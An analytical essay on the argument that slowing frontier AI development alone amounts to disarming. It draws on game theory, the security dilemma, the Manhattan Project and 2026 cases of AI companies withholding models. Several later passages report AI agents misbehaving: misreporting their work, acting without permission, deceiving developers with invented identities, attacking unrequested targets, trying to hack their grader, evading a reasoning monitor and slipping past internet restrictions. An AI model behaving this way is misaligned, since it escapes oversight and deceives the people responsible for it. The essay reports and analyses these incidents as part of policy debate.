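# Slowing AI development alone, and how beliefs about rivals drive arms races

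## The claim that slowing down alone amounts to disarming

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work. The leaders (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. For several years, some researchers, executives and politicians have wanted to slow this work because they fear that developers will lose control of very capable systems or that criminals and hostile states will use them. The usual reply is that rivals will not slow down.

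The disarmament argument claims that slowing AI development without matching restraint by rivals gives them a decisive advantage. The argument predates the current models. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, TechTarget reported, Senator Mike Rounds thought it riskier to pause "while our competitors leap ahead of us". In September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because China "will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). President Trump also refused, Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* puts the objection in the terms that give it its name: "Unilateral disarmament does not work".

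### Four premises

Politicians usually deliver the argument in one sentence, but it depends on four separate claims:

1. Rivals will continue whatever we do.
2. They are close enough to overtake us.
3. Coming second is worse than the risks of racing.
4. A lost lead cannot be regained.

The claim that slowing down alone amounts to disarming fails if any one of its assumptions is false. If rivals would slow down too, no one gains ground. If they are years behind, a pause of some months does little to reduce the lead. If second place is tolerable, or if racing is itself likely to end in disaster, the lead is not worth racing to keep. And if the leader can win the lead back, the setback from slowing down is temporary.

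*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the strongest case that rivals will continue. It argues against treaties, but its reasoning applies even more to slowing down without one, when rivals have promised nothing. Dodge and Hochberg contend that American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally opposed, and that Beijing likes AI arms control for two reasons. First, they say, Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to the rules while nobody does the same to Chinese companies. Second, it knows that it is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements as evidence that signed promises give little protection.

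The further behind China is, the more the leader can slow down without losing the lead, so the claim that China is behind weakens the claim that it is about to overtake. A defender can answer that the gap is shrinking, and Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, did report in July that China had spent the year closing it. Settling this requires measuring the lead, which the slogan about disarmament does not do.

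Trump told reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, criticises this remark as zero-sum. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine when he would be right if the race were for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an abrupt leap in military power (with gradual gains, other states would keep rough parity) and could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

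But those same conditions make the race more dangerous. A rival who expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the data centres first. Developers are most likely to lose control of a system when its abilities jump. Whoever controls such a system in the winning country also has a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. The danger therefore grows with the prize, which is a problem for anyone who cites only the prize. This does not settle which is larger, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that the contest with China is a race, or that it is worth running.

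The claim that a lost lead is lost for good gets the least supporting argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are close. If a follower can overtake the leader today, the country that loses the lead could later win it back. For the loss to be permanent, something must change around the moment of overtaking. The usual candidate is AI that does AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next and a small lead compounds. On that view, the disarmament argument is strong just before AI can do this research and much weaker at every earlier point.

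### Slower acquisition is not the surrender of a weapon

A state that scraps its missiles is weaker immediately, whereas a developer that slows its research keeps its models, chips and staff and loses relative position at a rate that depends on its rival's progress. Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead and the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's. If the leader halts completely, the follower catches up in twelve months. If the leader continues at half speed, the gap closes by half a month each month, and the follower catches up in twenty-four. In either case, the leader can watch the follower in the meantime and speed up again, though teams and chip orders take time to rebuild.

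That interval matters because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a state that can survive being cheated need not choose at the same moment as its rival. It can wait to see what the rival does. The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb was partly about whether the United States had that margin of safety. Opponents of a crash programme thought the margin was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates replied that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about the margin much more than about Soviet intentions.

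The word "disarming" is fair in some circumstances. The Free Beacon piece is about hacking, where attacks are constant and a defender with last year's tools may have no real defence. A rival's progress there directly destroys the value of what a country already has, so standing still does resemble giving something up. Dodge and Hochberg, however, insist that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a countable class of weapons is a category error. They mean this as an objection to treaties, but it applies equally to the metaphor of disarmament, since a country that invests more slowly in its industrial base has not disarmed.

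### What is held back, and who holds it back

"Slowing down" covers several different acts, and a rival gains very different amounts from each. A company can build a model, learn from it, and perhaps use it internally, but not release it, in which case it loses revenue but keeps the knowledge. It can slow its research, so that it takes longer to reach each new level of capability. Or it can halt, to varying degrees. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company might stop only its largest training runs, or also the small experiments through which it finds better methods, and that it could move the people involved to safety research and products instead of dismissing them.

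Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, draws a distinction that much of the public argument misses. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) An actor that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its spare months for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. The disarmament argument is about dropping out, and it hardly applies to burning a lead until the lead is nearly gone. Burning a lead has a different limitation, which is that a lead of a few months allows only a few months of safety work.

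The effects of slowing down alone depend on whether a company or a country does it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company that stops alone first falls behind its domestic competitors, and if they carry on, its country's position against China may hardly change. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that only a company with a lead can accept delays or extra monitoring, and that if the leaders paused, the firms behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The fear in this argument is that a less careful company will win, not that a country will be conquered. A state can end the domestic race by law, because it can bind all its companies at once. It can also slow its rival directly, for instance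 by denying it chips, as Dodge and Hochberg want.

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous argued publicly about this claim. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked what he called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop whether or not anyone else does. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. In that summary, a global pause would be best but probably will not happen. The fallback is for cautious companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and use their lead for safety, and a campaign that takes them out of the race damages that plan. Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters but doubts that people who stop and raise the alarm do it much harm.

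Irving replies that Alexander chose the weakest version of a pause. A company could instead stop, announce it, and resume if nobody followed. This begins as unilateral restraint, with no promise from anyone, and becomes conditional restraint, which lasts only if named rivals match it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes much the same for a country: pause now to buy time and show China that the intention is serious, negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail and Beijing seems set on racing regardless. Lifland accepts that the American lead is short, but not that anyone yet knows what China would do. Irving concedes that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

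### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model the problem in two ways. In both, countries A and B each decide whether to restrain themselves or race without seeing the other's decision. The numbers are A's payoffs, where higher is better, and B's are the same with the roles swapped. The first model is the prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
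|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is also better when A is unsure what B will do. Let *p* be the chance that B restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. The difference is 2 − *p*, which is positive for any probability, so A does better by racing whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both restrained.

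Exchanging the 3 and the 4 makes A prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The game is then a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a rabbit for fear that another will.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

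Restraint is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than two thirds.

A's choice now depends on what it believes the other country will do. Suppose each country would prefer mutual restraint but puts the chance that the other will restrain at 60 per cent. Restraint then has an expected value of 2.4 to each and racing 2.6, so both race, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. If each put the chance at 70 per cent, the values would be 2.8 and 2.7, and both would hold back. Both countries have the same aims in the two cases. Worse, once both are racing, each can point to the other's programme as proof that its suspicion was right. Jervis noticed that even voicing the suspicion can start this process, since a hunter who hears that the others doubt him has more reason to doubt them.

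Katzke and Futerman give an example that makes the same point. A country believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. The country considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent instead, it would refrain, even with the same values and the same machines.

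The prisoner's dilemma table fits AI only if each side would want to race even when certain that the other will hold back. Capri (2026) calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, but describes two countries that would both be safer with restraint and speed up only for fear of falling victim to each other. That fear is enough to make them race in either table. Trump's stated goal, to "dominate the future", sounds like a wish to race even if the other side holds back. Someone who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it, would not want to race in that case.

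Carlsmith's example shows how narrow the difference can be. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes alone and 10 per cent if neither country rushes. Count extinction as 0 and a world your country leads as 1, and suppose mutual restraint produces a world halfway in value between one you lead and one the rival leads. If a world the rival leads is worth 0.5 to you, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so you hold back if the rival does. If you see no value in a world the rival leads, the value of mutual restraint falls to 0.45 and you rush. The technical risks are the same in both cases, so your decision changes only because of your contempt for the rival.

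The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for restraining alone, and with those a country should restrain if it thinks the chance of reciprocity is better than one in nine. But if restraining alone scores −4 in the table above, the threshold rises to six sevenths. This is the strongest form of the disarmament argument. It doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma, because if coming second is terrible and permanent, even a country that sincerely wants restraint should be nearly certain of reciprocity first. The case for acting alone is strongest if a second racer adds so much danger that racing together is worse than being left behind, because restraint is then the right choice whatever the rival does. Carlsmith allows for this possibility, and also for a bleaker one in which the rival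 does not believe in the danger and would race no matter what it expected of others, so no assurance would change its choice.

People in a hurry tend to overlook the case in which both sides hold back. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps proposing a negotiated pause by both countries, and the other makes the same omission by repeatedly answering that America cannot pause alone.

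### The security dilemma

The tables assume that each side fears the other, and Jervis also explains where much of that fear comes from. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping but saw Germany's new fleet as useful only for attack. Jervis thought the British were partly right, since the German fleet was meant to be used against them. But they overlooked that their own navy could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whether or not they intended it to. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", he was describing a safeguard, but Katzke and Futerman observe that people in Beijing or Moscow would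 read it as a threat.

The right response to a rival depends on whether it is frightened or hostile, and the response that suits one makes the other more aggressive. Jervis contrasted two models of this problem in a 1976 book, which the MIT course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarise. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, believing that this will improve its behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, becomes more aggressive, the first concludes that it was too mild, and two states with minor differences end up in a confrontation. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. An aggressor takes a concession for weakness, demands more, and no longer believes the warnings when the conceding state finally stands firm. The remedy is to yield nothing.

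The notes list conditions that favour firmness: the rival knowingly has aims beyond those it declares, its claims are illegitimate, it is strong, and what it would gain adds to its power to take more. Dodge and Hochberg's picture of China meets nearly all of them, and AI capability is surely cumulative. But when a country slows down for its own safety, nobody has extorted the concession, so a rival has less reason to conclude that threats work, although it may still see an opening. Those on the spiral side also warn that states misjudge how aggressive their conduct looks because they think too well of themselves. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), that the openly domineering case for speed and the thoughtful, reluctant one lead to the same plan, in which we are the good guys and so must get there first. A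 rival can use the same reasoning to justify its own speed.

A spiral can also occur without anyone being foolish. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals that come from the security dilemma itself, in which a state knows that its precautions will alarm the other side and takes them anyway. Better information does not automatically end such a race, or one that has come to serve other purposes.

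The atomic bomb is the standard example of how a racer's beliefs about a rival can differ from the facts. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, grew largely out of fear that Germany would have one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the country still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war, and they gave up an industrial-scale effort, leaving a modest research programme. The American government did not know this and went on to build whole towns for the project. In late 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission that followed the armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg from which its scientists concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the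 project around then because the reason for it had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. The Allies' reasoning in 1942 was defensible, because with Hitler as the possible winner, restraining alone could have been so disastrous that even a small chance of a German bomb justified the effort. Still, they kept racing for more than two years after Germany had given up its industrial-scale effort, and by the time they found out, the war with Japan and the scale of what they had already built were reasons enough to finish.

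## Companies that held back their own models

Rotblat's departure did not slow the Manhattan Project, but a company with a model nobody else has can withhold more than he could. Since 2022, leading American developers have withheld a finished model at least three times without any promise that their rivals would do the same. The cases are recent and brief, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. But they show how rivals reacted, which proponents of the disarmament argument can otherwise only predict.

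### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic had an early version of Claude, its AI assistant, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but chose not to release it. Amodei said on an investor's podcast in February 2026 that he had feared a launch would start an arms race and pressure competitors to release powerful models without adequate safeguards. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026), and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost the market lead because of it. Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch (Willison, *Introducing Claude*, 2026).

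Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but the race began anyway. Because OpenAI had its own chatbot, Anthropic could delay the race only by the time between when Claude would have launched and when ChatGPT did. The two models are hard to compare because the public could not try the 2022 Claude, and ChatGPT's launch is the best available date for when a rival had caught up. On the day Claude came out, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

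Anthropic has since recovered and is now among the leaders, which is weak evidence against the premise that a lost lead is lost for good. It is weak because a chatbot in 2022 could not do AI research, so a small head start could not compound.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. He also admits a tension in its strategy, since a careful company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. His critics think the company has favoured speed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models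 that the company described as frontier. If so, the 2022 delay was an exception rather than the start of a policy.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for ordinary customers, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These customers still did not get the full hacking ability. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic kept it limited to Glasswing participants even when it sold a later version, Fable 5.1.

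Some people suspected a publicity stunt. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been launched publicly without catastrophe. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

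Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence, explains most of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, but Glasswing's members received a much stronger version in April, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the April version from GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's researchers built a single index from about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

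The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. This weakness in the evidence matters less for judging Anthropic's restraint than for judging the model, because Anthropic supplied defenders with both the model and the money before it sold anything comparable to the public.

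Epoch AI's figures also give a rough idea of how long the lead would last. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would match the April Mythos about four months later, in August. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. That is the maximum score, so a rival had caught up with Mythos Preview on this test within five months at most. The date is less certain for hacking in general. OpenAI worried that its model had seen the test material in training, and it built a second test from newer flaws. On that test it compared GPT-6 Astra with its own previous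 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and not with Mythos.

Anthropic lost nine weeks of general sales and spent heavily on credits, but the scores show no sign that it fell behind technically. It kept developing its models, and Mythos 5, released in the same week as Epoch AI's review, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

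The other leading companies didn't use the interval to sell unrestricted hacking models either. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to users vetted through a programme called Daybreak, and Google offered a more permissive model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to vetted defenders. This looks like what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practice spreads because recruits and customers come to expect it. Futurum Group's analysts write that the three companies reached the same conclusion independently, which is at least as plausible, since none of them wants to have supplied the model used in a major attack.

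### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Less than four weeks later, it dropped the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The new model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and told reporters that the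 model had fallen just short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It held back only the flagship, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale in the meantime. The damage to the company is hard to estimate in money. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes users promising to switch to Anthropic and investors already nervous about safety problems. The news also broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had launched models in the past.

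Rivals do not seem to have overtaken the company while it waited. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was therefore 0.3 points below GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at long tasks, so nothing in these scores suggests that a rival had caught up with GPT-6.1 Astra by mid-November. The comparison is inexact because Fable's score leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used, and because outsiders could not test GPT-6.1 Astra.

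The gain in safety is less clear. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment (how far a model does what people want), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI seems to have repaired most of the damage without improving on September's standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks that even equal scores mean lost ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

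The standard applied in September was itself in dispute, and a company can apply its own standard honestly but still have set it in the wrong place. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date", partly because it had never attacked the decoy targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 per cent of the time. Jackson writes that on the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it had invented identities to deceive software developers.

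GPT-6.1 Astra was kept from release because it misreported its work and overstepped its instructions. These faults were dangerous, but they would also have annoyed paying customers, so holding the model back was partly in the company's commercial interest. A company would face a harder test with a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else. Mythos Preview is closer to that case, and Anthropic had an equivalent model on general sale, with safeguards, after nine weeks.

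### Why withholding is not slowing

Companies use what they learn from a withheld model to build the next one. OpenAI said it would make future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and it has used the GPT-6.2 models internally. Internal use matters more as models become better at AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's staff can use such a model before the public can. Anthropic recognises the problem to some extent, since it promises to publish risk reports on any unreleased model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

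Rivals learn less from a model they cannot use, because they cannot study its behaviour or distil it (train their own model on its answers). OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it launched GPT-6.2. Knowledge still spreads in other ways, such as through staff who change employer and through announcements. After 7 April, every competitor knew that a model like Mythos could be built.

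Withholding a model can therefore preserve or even widen a company's technical lead, which is nearly the opposite of disarming. In the long run, the company would lose sales revenue that helps pay for the chips and data centres behind its next model, but nine weeks is too short for that to matter much. Futurum Group's analysts say the models that businesses can buy are a step behind what the companies know their models can do. Withholding also does little to reassure anyone abroad, because a foreign government cannot easily tell whether the company has slowed down or is concealing how far ahead it is.

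OpenAI slowed its own development in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, after a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its equipment. It also held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

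Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large run, and in November it reported a higher score than Anthropic's on Agents' Last Exam. Comparing the length of a pause with the size of a company's lead predicts this result for a stop of a few weeks. The case doesn't show what would happen in a year-long halt, and the two companies were close enough that OpenAI might have lost first place if it had stopped for slightly longer.

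### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies were holding back models alone, but they were also rewriting their policies so that they would not always have to. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

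In April 2025 OpenAI revised this framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously refused to release any model it rated above medium risk, would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI could have used that exception when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on sale for almost three months. Instead, it based its public case for release on its own safeguards.

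Anthropic's revision went further because the company had promised more. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's record of changes describes the 2024 version as keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

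People disagree about whether the old promise ever meant pausing alone. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that an early explanation of such policies mentioned escape clauses and expressed more hope for government action than for voluntary restraint. Another replied that it would be strange for a promise to delay "if needed" to silently mean "unless others are not delaying". Anthropic's own account supports the second reading, since the company writes that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

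Anthropic justified the change with the disarmament argument, applied to companies. If a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

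Anthropic replaced the old promise with some narrower ones in an appendix about competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The appendix contains no promise for the case in the last row of this table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
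| Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |
| A competitor is close and its safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

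Anthropic's promise about a clear lead is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and its promise about careful competitors is conditional restraint. Together they resemble a sensible strategy for a trust dilemma. But Anthropic is bound to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. In the payoff tables, this means requiring a probability of restraint close to one. When in doubt, Anthropic is free to continue. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could supply some of the evidence if every serious competitor admitted them.

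The promise to match careful competitors stops applying once a single company is careless. Suppose two developers would each wait as long as everyone else does, and a third releases a dangerous model. Both may now go ahead, although neither has changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic would reply, correctly, that competition works this way whatever it writes down, and that a pause by one company would not remove the third company's model from the world. But a second dangerous model can still add to the danger, particularly if people fear losing control of the systems themselves. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the stricter promise before it was tested.

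In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by making this change, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. He also raises the effect on other developers, asking, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Both companies behaved better in the following months than that reaction would suggest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause alone, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when it could have lowered its standards. The companies' policies were poor predictors of their behavior, and this time the companies were more cautious than the policies suggested. Nothing obliges them to do so again when the stakes or the competition are greater. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision in September but finds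 it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's at all. The companies that are behind, among which he names Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have the strongest reason to rush, and a leader's private restraint does not bind them. He wants governments to assess whether new models are safe enough to release.

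## The 2026 call by AI leaders to slow the frontier together

Two weeks before news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down. The leaders of Google and xAI also agreed, in response to an appeal from Amodei. They all supported pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping development, but each company's participation depended on what the others did.

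### From petition to plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition warning that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

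The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. None of them had slowed down first because, according to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. In a trust dilemma, seeing rivals' senior researchers publicly ask for the option of slowing down is a reason to doubt those rivals less, though a weak one because signing is easy.

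On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

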